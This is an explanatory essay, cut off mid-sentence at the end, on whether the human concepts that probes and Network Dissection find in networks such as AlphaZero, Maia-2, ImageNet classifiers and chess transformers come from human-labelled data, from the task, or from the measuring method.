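# Do the human concepts found in neural networks come from human-labelled data?

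## What a concept probe measures and where people can influence the result

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. A training procedure sets the weights, and no programmer decides what the numbers in the middle of the calculation represent. Yet researchers keep finding human concepts in those middle numbers, such as "dog" in networks that sort photographs or "king safety" in networks that play chess. The origin of these concepts is in dispute. People produced, chose and often labelled the data most networks learn from, so a network may contain "dog" only because people put that concept into the data.

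In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) raised the concern that the human concepts in the best-known earlier findings might come from the training data. Those networks had trained only on human-generated data, and the classifiers among them were trained to predict human categories. The team therefore studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and found many human chess concepts there too. They mainly used linear probes, which are small models that predict a concept's value from the numbers inside a network. People influence the probe as well as the training, so finding human concepts in a network trained without human data does not by itself settle where those concepts come from.

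### From an input to a representation

In an example chess position, White is to move and has a rook on d1 and a king on g1. Black has a queen on d8 and a king on g8, and nothing stands between the rook and the queen. A network can calculate only with numbers, so programmers convert the position into a stack of 8-by-8 grids, with one number for each square. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess network Maia-2, describes a stack of 18. Twelve grids show where each side's six kinds of piece are, and the other six record whose turn it is, the castling rights and the square for a possible en-passant capture. In the grid for White's rooks, the number at d1 is 1 and the other 63 numbers are 0. AlphaZero uses more grids, 119, mainly because its input also includes the seven preceding positions.

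A photograph of a lion on the savannah is converted into numbers in a similar way. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour intensities each, or 150,528 numbers.

The network then processes the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list, mostly by taking weighted sums and replacing negative results with zero. AlphaZero has 20 such layers before its output stage, and each produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. Together, the activations that a layer computes for one input are that layer's representation of the input. AlphaZero's final output is a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result, while an image classifier's is a probability for each category.

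McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a value to each input. For the position above, "The playing side can capture the opponent's queen" has the value 1, since the rook can take the queen on d8. "The playing side has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop" has the value 0. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns or a score for how freely the pieces can move. For the photograph, "contains a lion" has the value 1. The definition is deliberately minimal, and a function can meet it without anyone understanding the concept.

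### The probe and its scores

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure a network at many places without disturbing it. The researcher runs many inputs through the trained network, saves one layer's activations for each input, and pairs them with the concept's value for that input. The researcher then trains a small model, the probe, to predict that value from the activations, without changing the network's weights.

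For a concept with a range of values, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the bias:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here z₁ to zₙ are the layer's activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and b is the bias. For a yes/no concept the probe passes the same sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

g(z) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

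A sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The probe's answer is "yes" when the result is above 0.5.

A probe on one AlphaZero layer has 16,384 weights, enough to fit chance patterns in its training sample. To guard against this, McGrath and colleagues penalised the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and scored each probe on positions it had not trained on. For concepts with a range of values, they trained on 100,000 positions and tested on another 30,000.

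The score for such concepts is the coefficient of determination, r². It compares the probe's errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the concept's average value:

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an average squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, then r² = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A probe that predicts perfectly scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0.

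For yes/no concepts the natural measure is the share of correct answers, but rare concepts make it misleading. If only one position in twenty contains a threat of checkmate, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. McGrath and colleagues therefore balanced their data so that "yes" and "no" were equally common, which makes blind guessing right half the time, and then rescaled:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

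A score of 0.70 means that the probe got 85% of the balanced positions right, not 70%, because 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, so scores for the two kinds of concept are on the same scale.

These scores measure how easily a weighted sum can extract a concept from a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer computes its activations from the input, so no layer can hold more information about the position than the input did, but it may hold that information in a form that is easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw code for the image. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the danger in time.

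A weighted sum over the raw grids can add a fixed amount for a rook on d1 and another for a queen on d8, but it cannot add an amount only when both pieces are there and the file between them is empty. McGrath and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a later layer has computed a grid with a positive number on the square of any queen that the playing side can capture. A probe on that layer only needs to add up 64 activations. Even then, the penalty on weights may zero out squares where such queens rarely appear, so the score can understate what the layer contains. A weighted sum over the raw grids can, however, count bishops, so a high score for the two-bishops concept deep in the network is poor evidence that the network learned anything about it. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with baselines, such as a probe on the raw input or on an untrained network with random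 weights.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, therefore interprets a rising score as information becoming more accessible to an observer who can use only linear functions. It also warns that a probe captures correlation, so the score alone cannot show whether a layer holds the concept itself or something that usually accompanies it.

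### Three ways to train a network

In supervised training, people supply a target for every input, such as the category "lion" for a photograph of a lion. The network computes an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the target. The training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the data itself. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) analyses a common form, in which a program cuts two random crops from each photograph and alters them with flips, colour changes and blur. The loss is low when the network computes similar representations for crops of the same photograph and dissimilar ones for crops of different photographs. The calculation uses no category names such as "lion", but the designers still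 decide which changes the network should learn to ignore.

In self-play, a game-playing network learns only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with random weights and no built-in knowledge of chess except the rules. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore possible continuations and produced better move probabilities than the network's own. The loss measured how far the network's probabilities were from those of the search, and how far its forecast of the result was from the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win).

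### Four routes of human influence

People can influence a claim such as "this network represents dogs" at up to four points: the network's training targets, the choice of its training inputs, the labels the probe learns from, and the analyst's choice of concepts and test inputs.

An image classifier's training targets are human categories, so every dog photograph comes with the human category "dog". Captions supply human concepts less directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the network CLIP to match texts with images, using 400 million pairs from the internet. They note that other researchers had described similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, so you can't tell from a method's name whether people supplied the targets. A caption is still a human label, because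 it attaches a person's words to an image.

Recorded games are a less obvious case. They are human-generated data, meaning inputs that people made or chose, whether or not anyone labelled them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a chess network with AlphaZero's general design that was trained on human games instead of self-play games to predict the move a person actually made. Every target was therefore a human decision, although no annotator labelled anything. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia's successor on additional targets, such as which piece the player moved and whether the move gave check. It would therefore be unsurprising if a probe found "this move gives check" in Maia-2.

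**Training inputs.** People also choose the data a network learns from, and this choice still influences the network when the labels are removed. The clearest case is ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of the research on image networks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers built the version with 1,000 categories. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered the category names into image search engines. They then paid online workers to check whether each photograph showed the category, and kept only those that won a convincing majority of votes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that each photograph's label is the WordNet entry used in the search that found it.

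Deleting the labels from such a collection does not undo the effect of the searches. Since 2012, ImageNet's 1,000 categories have included 120 dog breeds, each with at least 732 training photographs. At least 87,840 of the 1,281,167 training photographs, about 7%, are therefore included because someone searched for a dog breed. A self-supervised network that separates terriers from spaniels after training on ImageNet was trained on unusually many dog photographs because of the categories people chose.

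The framing of the photographs also matters. ImageNet pictures mostly show a single object near the centre, so two crops of one picture usually show parts of the same thing. In a picture of a living room, one crop may show the couch and the other a refrigerator, but the training still pushes the network to represent them the same way. To test the effect of framing, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one self-supervised method on about 118,000 photographs of whole scenes, and again on as many crops around single objects from the same collection. On test pictures with one object each, the network trained on object crops scored 75.3 out of 100, against 71.9 for the network trained on scenes. On ordinary test photographs, the scene-trained network did better, with 64.4 against 59.6. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that objects which often appear together, or familiar backgrounds, may have helped it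 there. Human annotators had drawn the boxes that defined the object crops, so the experiment also shows how annotation can influence a network that never receives a label.

People also curated the inputs to other systems. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's image-text pairs with 500,000 search queries, mainly words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, plus the remaining WordNet entries. They took at most 20,000 pairs for each query, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. For Maia-3, *Chessformer* (2026) used fast games from the website Lichess, dropped moves made under time pressure and resampled the games so that weak and strong players counted equally.

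**Probe labels.** A probe learns from examples with known values, which come from people or from programs that people wrote. Alain and Bengio trained their probes on ResNet-50 using the same ImageNet categories that the network had been trained on. The probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. This is a good measure of how readable the taught categories become with depth, but it doesn't show whether the network would have developed those categories without being taught them.

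In chess the labels usually come from software. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more themselves. Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish as using handcrafted features, such as king safety, pawn structure and mobility, with weights set by both people and automatic tuning. A probe for king safety therefore tests for king safety as Stockfish 8 calculates it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary, since other programs, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would all assess positions differently. A low probe score may mean that the network lacks the concept or that it weighs the same dangers differently.

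**The analyst's choice of concepts and test inputs.** A probe can find only the concepts that the analyst chose to test. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared single units of image networks with a list of 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and noted that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is missing from the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* similarly argues that people have mostly studied AlphaZero through what they already knew about chess, which limits what they can discover.

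The test inputs can change the result even when the network stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) named 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, using two different sets of labelled photographs. Sixty neurons received very different names; one was "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. The team also used each photo set to compute a direction in the network's activations for each of 32 concepts. The directions predicted their concepts reasonably well, but the two directions for each concept had an average similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Part of the reason may be that concepts occur at different rates in the two sets, since dogs appear in 12% of one and 0.5% of the other. Each photo set came with its own labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect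 of the photographs from the effect of the labels. It does show that a concept's name and direction can depend heavily on material that the network never trained on.

Training without labels removes human influence only through the training targets. *SELECT* (2024), a benchmark of ways to assemble image collections, notes that self-supervised methods still benefit from curated images and still rely on well-defined labels when researchers test them. AlphaZero also removes the route through the training inputs, because it generates its own games. People did supply the rules and an input format with a separate grid for each kind of piece, so the concept "bishop" was built in, though "king safety" was not. Even with AlphaZero, people can influence the result through the remaining two routes. McGrath and colleagues took their test positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games, because a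 fixed set let them compare the network fairly at different stages of training.

| System | Training targets | Training inputs | Probe labels | Concepts and test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | Open: human categories | Open: photographs that people searched for by category name and then checked | Open: often the same categories | Open: usually everyday objects in labelled photographs |
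| CLIP, trained on captions | Open: human text for each image | Open: web images found with 500,000 queries | Open: categories from labelled image sets | Open: the image sets that researchers choose |
| Self-supervised network on ImageNet photographs | Closed: the target is a match between crops | Open: the same photographs as for the classifier | Open: human categories | Open: the same choices as for the classifier |
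| Maia-2, trained on human games | Open: the moves that people played | Open: positions from human games | Open: values for human chess concepts | Open: chess concepts that people already use |
| AlphaZero | Closed: search results and game results | Closed: its own games | Open: Stockfish 8's functions and 116 written by the researchers | Open: known chess concepts, positions from human games |

The human-data explanation is that researchers find human concepts in networks because human labels or examples put them there. The task explanation is that any capable learner would tend to form these concepts because of the task and the structure of the world, whoever supplies the data. The measurement explanation is that much of the apparent match comes from the probe, its labels or the analyst's choice of concepts.

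## The case that human labels put the concepts into the network

McGrath and colleagues begin their AlphaZero paper by listing human concepts that other researchers had found in earlier networks. An image classifier had single units that responded to mountain tops or snow, language models held information about syntax, and a network trained on both images and text held some surprisingly sophisticated concepts. McGrath and colleagues give two reasons why these findings might not generalise. The first is that the networks were fairly simple and none of them outperformed people. The second is the human-data explanation, that the concepts may have come from human data and human categories.

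### The argument for label-free evidence

Written out as an argument, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The networks in which researchers first found human concepts had trained on data that people made or chose, often with human categories as the targets.
2. Training changes a network in whatever way reduces its errors. If the targets depend on a human concept, a capable network will come to represent that concept, even if the concept is useful for nothing else.
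3. These networks would therefore have contained the concepts whether or not the task and the world favour them.
4. So finding the concepts there gives little reason to expect them in a network that trained without human data.

The second premise holds even for arbitrary categories. Suppose annotators invented a category "blick" for photographs that contain either a teapot or a bicycle. A good classifier trained on their labels would represent "blick", and a probe would find it, although only the labels connect teapots with bicycles. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that image networks can fit even random labels on their training pictures.

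The conclusion is only that the early findings are weak evidence. The same concepts might still have appeared without human data. The human-data explanation makes the stronger prediction that the concepts would then be mostly missing. Testing this requires a network trained without such data.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice of network. Take one concept, such as "dog", and two possibilities: either it gets into networks only through human data, or the task and the world would produce it anyway. Suppose both seem equally likely at first. After a high probe score, the probability of the task explanation is then

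P(task | high score) = P(high score | task) / [P(high score | task) + P(high score | human data)]

| Network and probe (all figures invented) | Chance of a high score if only human data produces the concept | Chance of a high score if the task produces it | Probability of the task explanation after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| Trained without human data | 20% | 90% | 82% |
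| Trained without human data, but with a probe that often succeeds anyway | 70% | 90% | 56% |

We would expect a high score in the label-trained network under either explanation, so getting one only moves the probability from 50% to 49%. In the network without human data, the same score raises it to 82%. A low score there would be just as useful, because it would lower the probability to 11%.

The last row shows how the measuring method can spoil the test, such as when a probe can detect the concept directly in the raw input. Self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet fall between the first two rows, because people still found the dog photographs by searching for dogs.

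### Network Dissection

Vision researchers made this kind of comparison before AlphaZero existed. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to count the human concepts in a network and compared networks trained on labels with ten self-supervised ones. Zhou and colleagues then extended the comparison to twelve self-supervised networks.

Their method needs no probe, because it tests single units. They merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. Every concept corresponds to an English word, and most of the pictures have a label for each pixel. They then ran all the pictures through convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same small filter across the whole picture and so produces a coarse map of where it responded.

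For each unit, the team set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all locations in all pictures. They enlarged the unit's maps to the size of the pictures, kept the regions above the threshold, and compared these regions with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

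A perfect match scores 1. The team called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, the team assigned it the one with the highest score. The team then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer.

The cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the dogs in the collection cover 30,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The score is 2,000 / 38,000, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a dog detector although four-fifths of its regions lie outside dogs. The best units scored much higher, with some bus and aeroplane detectors above 0.25. Other cut-offs gave different numbers of detectors but much the same ranking of networks. The team also asked people to judge the automatic names. In the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, the judges accepted 71% of the names, compared with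 91% of descriptions written by other people.

**The rotation test.** Because there were 1,197 concepts, a unit might match one of them by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to classify scenes. They replaced the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixing was a rotation in 256-dimensional space, which can be reversed exactly, so it lost no information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

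Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the rotated layer was about as useful as the original. When they retrained the layers above it to classify scenes, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% when they did the same without the rotation. If the original units had matched human concepts by accident, the mixtures should have matched about as many. They matched fewer, so training had aligned single units with human concepts, though the test can't show whether the labels or the task was responsible.

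The test also shows how this method differs from a linear probe. A probe can undo a rotation by choosing different weights, so it may easily find a concept that has no detector. A low detector count means few single units match named concepts, but the layer may still contain information about those concepts.

The self-supervised networks learned without labels, from tasks such as colouring grey pictures, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. All but one of the twelve used AlexNet or a close relative, so differences in design played little part. Among the AlexNet networks, the one trained on scene labels had the most detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A shortage of object labels can't explain this, since Broden has 584 object classes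 and only 47 textures. Zhou and colleagues concluded that such tasks are much weaker than a large annotated dataset at producing interpretable concepts.

The human-data explanation predicts this, and another result also supports the explanation. When the team trained a network to write captions, using five human captions for each photograph, many object detectors emerged. Words seemed to have much the same effect as category labels. However, the captioning network is only loosely comparable with the self-supervised networks because it had a newer and deeper design (ResNet-18), and the team had found that deeper designs tend to have more detectors.

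**Changing the labels.** Zhou and colleagues also continued training an ImageNet object-classification network on scene categories, and did the reverse. After the switch to scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs now detected waterfalls, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows. The researchers point out that horses and cows are common in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". After the switch to ImageNet, whose categories include 120 dog breeds, several units became dog detectors.

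So the concepts partly followed the labels. But the photographs changed too, and either change could have caused the shift. More than half of the 256 units also kept their concept when the categories changed completely (139 after the switch to scenes and 135 after the switch to objects). Of the 117 units that changed after the switch to scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. With the new labels, the network seems to have found new uses for visual patterns it could already detect.

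Broden covers only concepts that people had already named, so a unit that detects "the corner of a room", an example from Zhou and colleagues, would get no credit. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly. These gaps probably lower the scores of self-supervised networks more, because training a classifier on ImageNet's English nouns encourages it to divide pictures along the same lines as Broden, while training a network to solve jigsaw puzzles does not.

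The other reply is that the self-supervised methods were early and weak. Zhou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each network's activations and tested them on three other photograph collections. Classifiers that used the self-supervised networks did much worse. In general, the more object detectors a network had, the better its classifiers did. The self-supervised networks may have lacked object detectors because they had learned little about pictures in general, and stronger methods might produce more detectors without labels. Self-supervised vision networks have improved greatly since 2017, so the 2017 result doesn't show what today's networks contain.

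Some details of the comparison favour the task explanation. The network that learned to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour. The network that predicted sounds had some detectors for objects and parts, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps with that task. Neither network had labels, yet their concepts differed in ways that fit their tasks. The most successful network also fits the human-data explanation poorly, because its labels named scenes, while many of its units detected objects.

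### Chess networks that imitate people

Networks trained on human chess games allow a different test, because the players range from beginners to masters. If the concepts come from the players, a network that imitates stronger players might contain more of the sophisticated concepts.

The original Maia was a set of nine networks covering ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on games by players of about the same strength. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of the time. Maia-2 is a single network that Tang and colleagues trained on 169 million human games. It also takes both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories, as input, so researchers can give it the same position at different skill settings without changing its weights.

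*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applied the AlphaZero probing methods to networks trained to emulate players of different strengths. The probes could decode human chess concepts from these networks, and for many concepts they did better when the network emulated stronger players. Simple concepts were easiest to decode in early layers, while complex ones emerged in later layers.

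The Maia-2 results are more mixed. Tang and colleagues found that probe scores for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position rose with the skill setting, but scores for two simpler concepts, having both bishops and being able to capture the opponent's queen, stayed flat. *Playing Dumb*, the latest of these studies, tested 172 yes/no concepts, of which 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right 96% of the time on balanced data, or 0.92 on a scale where guessing scores 0. A typical concept's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 skill settings.

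Probes trained at one skill setting also worked at the others. Those from the highest setting still reached about 93% at the lowest, so Maia-2 represents these concepts in nearly the same way whether it imitates a beginner or an expert. This held even though the researchers chose positions in which the lowest setting leads to a serious mistake and the highest to the best move.

The two patterns are compatible. A single network uses the same weights for all skill settings, so whatever it learned from experts remains available when it imitates beginners. A program can also compute each of the 172 concepts from the current position, without looking ahead. An overall evaluation, however, depends on what may happen later, which stronger players judge better. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a related effect in Maia-3, where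 raising only the skill input made deeper layers more involved. The paper compares this with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead.

None of this evidence shows whether the concepts come from the human data or from the task, because a network trained to imitate people gets both together. Expert games might teach a network more human concepts, but predicting expert moves might also be a harder task that requires those concepts, as playing well does.

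Maia-2's training targets make its high scores even less surprising. Tang and colleagues trained it to predict the human move, which piece that move captured, if any, and which moves were legal. A network that can list the legal moves already has most of what it needs to tell whether its side can capture the queen. *Playing Dumb* also reports no score for the raw input or for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 96% depends on training.

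Move predictions roughly indicate how much good play alone leads to human-like choices. Tang and colleagues compared Maia-2 with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that learned through self-play. Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2's first choice matched the human move 53.3% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the best-matching version of Leela. Most of the agreement did not require imitation, because people try to find good moves and Leela is built to find them. But different reasoning can lead to the same move, so this comparison can't show that the two networks share concepts.

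### A test with shuffled starting positions

Another way to look for the influence of human games is to test a network on Chess960. This variant has almost the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. Players can't rely on memorised openings, though ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. If a network learned "centre control" only as a set of patterns common in ordinary games, the concept should be harder to find in Chess960 positions that lack those patterns.

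Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, ran this test on a chess network with 270 million weights. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had trained the network, a transformer like most language models, for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, about grandmaster level, without searching through future moves.

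The training positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess, but the targets came from Stockfish 16, not the players. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion examples, and the network learned to predict these estimates. Humans influenced the targets indirectly. As Ruoss and colleagues explain, Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small neural network, which was trained using scores from an earlier Stockfish version with human rules of thumb.

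Lomasov and colleagues studied six strategic concepts. For standard chess they used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960 they assembled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by players rated above 2200. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table gives the accuracy of one kind, an ordinary linear probe with a sigmoid, for which guessing would be right half the time.

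| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 77.0% | 72.5% | −4.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 77.2% | 70.4% | −6.8 |
| Centre control | 70.6% | 69.2% | −1.5 |
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% | −11.7 |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% | −9.5 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% | −9.3 |

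Accuracy fell for every concept and with every type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10–20%, which is too high for their own figures. The drops range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with averages of 7.2, 7.4 and 8.2 for the three types of probe. The linear probes still did clearly better than guessing on Chess960, so much of what they had learned carried over.

The linear probes also became less accurate with depth. On standard positions, they were right about 70–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but only 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift from human concepts to "alien" ones that win games. A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers have to produce an estimate for one move, and the network may drop information it no longer needs. In the ImageNet classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, the categories became easier to read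 with depth, but they were the training targets. This contrast fits the second premise of the human-data argument, that concepts people use as targets stay readable up to the output, while other concepts may not.

The input may also partly explain the high scores in early layers. The linear probe read the activations at the point where the network receives its chosen move. If that move pushes the a-pawn, it strongly suggests that the position belongs under "advancing the a, b or c pawns". A probe on the raw input would have shown how much this matters, but the study did not include that baseline or one using an untrained network.

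**Memorisation or unfamiliar positions?** Lomasov and colleagues conclude from the drop on Chess960 that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of real conceptual understanding. The network can't have memorised whole positions on a large scale. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in their test games also occurred in training, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of their test puzzles did, and the network solved 95.4% of all the test puzzles. It could still have learned smaller patterns common in human games, such as a castled king behind three pawns, and a concept tied to them would work less well in Chess960.

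However, networks often do worse on inputs unlike their training data, and this can happen even to a network that has learned a general concept. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer of the same size on nearly the same positions to predict Stockfish's best move. In full games of Chess960, 99.4% of its moves were legal, although nothing in its training had forced it to choose legal moves. Its Lichess rating was 1571 in Chess960, above 42.9% of players, and 1550 in standard chess, above 48.5%, so it did slightly worse in Chess960 relative to other players.

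The same network did much worse against weakened versions of Stockfish, coming third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both variants, while people depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so human opponents also play worse in Chess960. Playing worse there wouldn't show that people lack the concept of centre control. The study didn't use probes, so it can't explain the drop that Lomasov and colleagues measured, but it shows that a network of this kind can apply much of what it learned to unfamiliar positions.

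The probes may also be responsible for part of the drop. A probe trained on standard positions can use any clue that goes with a concept there, even one unrelated to the concept in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues acknowledge that the Chess960 positions may also be harder. For all six concepts, the linear probe they trained and tested on Chess960 alone did worse than the one trained on standard chess. Harder positions could explain this, but so could having only 240 positions to learn from.

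The small sample also makes the figure for each concept uncertain. If a probe is right on 70% of 80 positions, 40 with the concept and 40 without, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A drop of 4.5 points for one concept could easily be chance. The overall drop is harder to attribute to chance because all six concepts moved in the same direction.

Even if the network does rely on familiar patterns, they need not have come from human players. AlphaZero also trained only on games from the standard starting position, and such games have typical patterns whoever plays them. If a self-play network were tested on the same positions with the same probes, a similar drop in scores would favour unfamiliar positions as the explanation, while a much smaller drop would make human games a more plausible source of the fragile patterns. Lomasov and colleagues tested no self-play network, so their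 result fits both explanations.

### Language models

The human-data explanation, which McGrath and colleagues say may apply to language models, is hardest to test for those models. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning, but people wrote nearly all of the text, so both the input and the target are human choices, much like the moves Maia learned to predict.

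Text also names and explains concepts, which game records do not. Maia-2 could learn about king safety only from positions, moves and results. A language model's training text may also include chess books that define the term, give examples and explain why a move was careless.

Ruoss and colleagues included one language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in their chess comparison. It received each game as a written list of moves and solved 66.5% of the puzzles, while AlphaZero's network solved 56.1% without search. If a probe found "king safety" in the language model, the concept might come from explanations in chess books, from the recorded moves of people who protected their kings, or from the structure of chess itself, which makes an exposed king dangerous for any player. The probe would probably score high in all three cases.

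Language has no equivalent of AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. A chess program can generate its own games because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, but a model that never trained on human text would have no human language to learn. Researchers could remove every passage that mentions a concept and train a new model on the rest. That would test whether the model needs explicit explanations, but it wouldn't remove the human influence, because the text would still include games by people who castle early without ever writing the words "king safety".

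Evidence about language models therefore has to come partly from other kinds of network. McGrath and colleagues argue that if human-understandable concepts appear in AlphaZero, they are likely to appear elsewhere too. This inference is more convincing for concepts that are very useful for a task, such as an attack on the king in chess, than for concepts that depend on human customs, such as politeness or legal ownership. Those would be of little use to a network trained without human data.

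## The case that the task and the world produce the concepts

The inference from AlphaZero to other networks depends on the broader claim that some concepts are so useful that almost any capable learner will form them. Researchers have proposed several versions of this claim, which differ on what learners will have in common.

### What learners are supposed to share

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a short summary of a system that omits most of its details but keeps what matters for predicting the rest of the world. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer can replace the star with a mass and a position, because the movements of its atoms make almost no difference at that distance. The same summary works for comets and spacecraft. The hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be summarized this way, that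 a wide range of learners will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. It applies only to things that appear in a learner's data, so a network that never receives a picture of snow need not have a concept of snow.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The theorem gives conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Suppose the agents observe the left and right halves of animal photographs, X₁ and X₂, and one agent uses the variable S, the species. S must meet two conditions:

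- Mediation: once you know S, one half tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each half is enough to work out S on its own.

Let M be whatever the other agent uses to explain the connection between the halves. By redundancy, S always equals both g(X₁) and h(X₂). Once M is known, the halves are independent, so g(X₁) and h(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. So knowing M fixes S, which makes S a function of M.

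This is the exact version of the result, and Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows small errors in the conditions. But the agents must already agree in their predictions, which few networks and people do. The two halves of a real photograph also share lighting and background, so species alone would not satisfy mediation. And the function could be very complicated, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe would find S in the other agent's activations.

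In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the claim that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in different networks trained on different tasks. They found curve detectors, for example, in several designs of image network, but regarded this evidence as anecdotal. Some shared features, such as a detector for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, have no everyday name, so universality could be true even if few shared features were human concepts. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, agreement between networks does not imply that people can interpret what the networks share.

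Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a claim about similarities between inputs. They describe a representation by its kernel, which gives a similarity score for every pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

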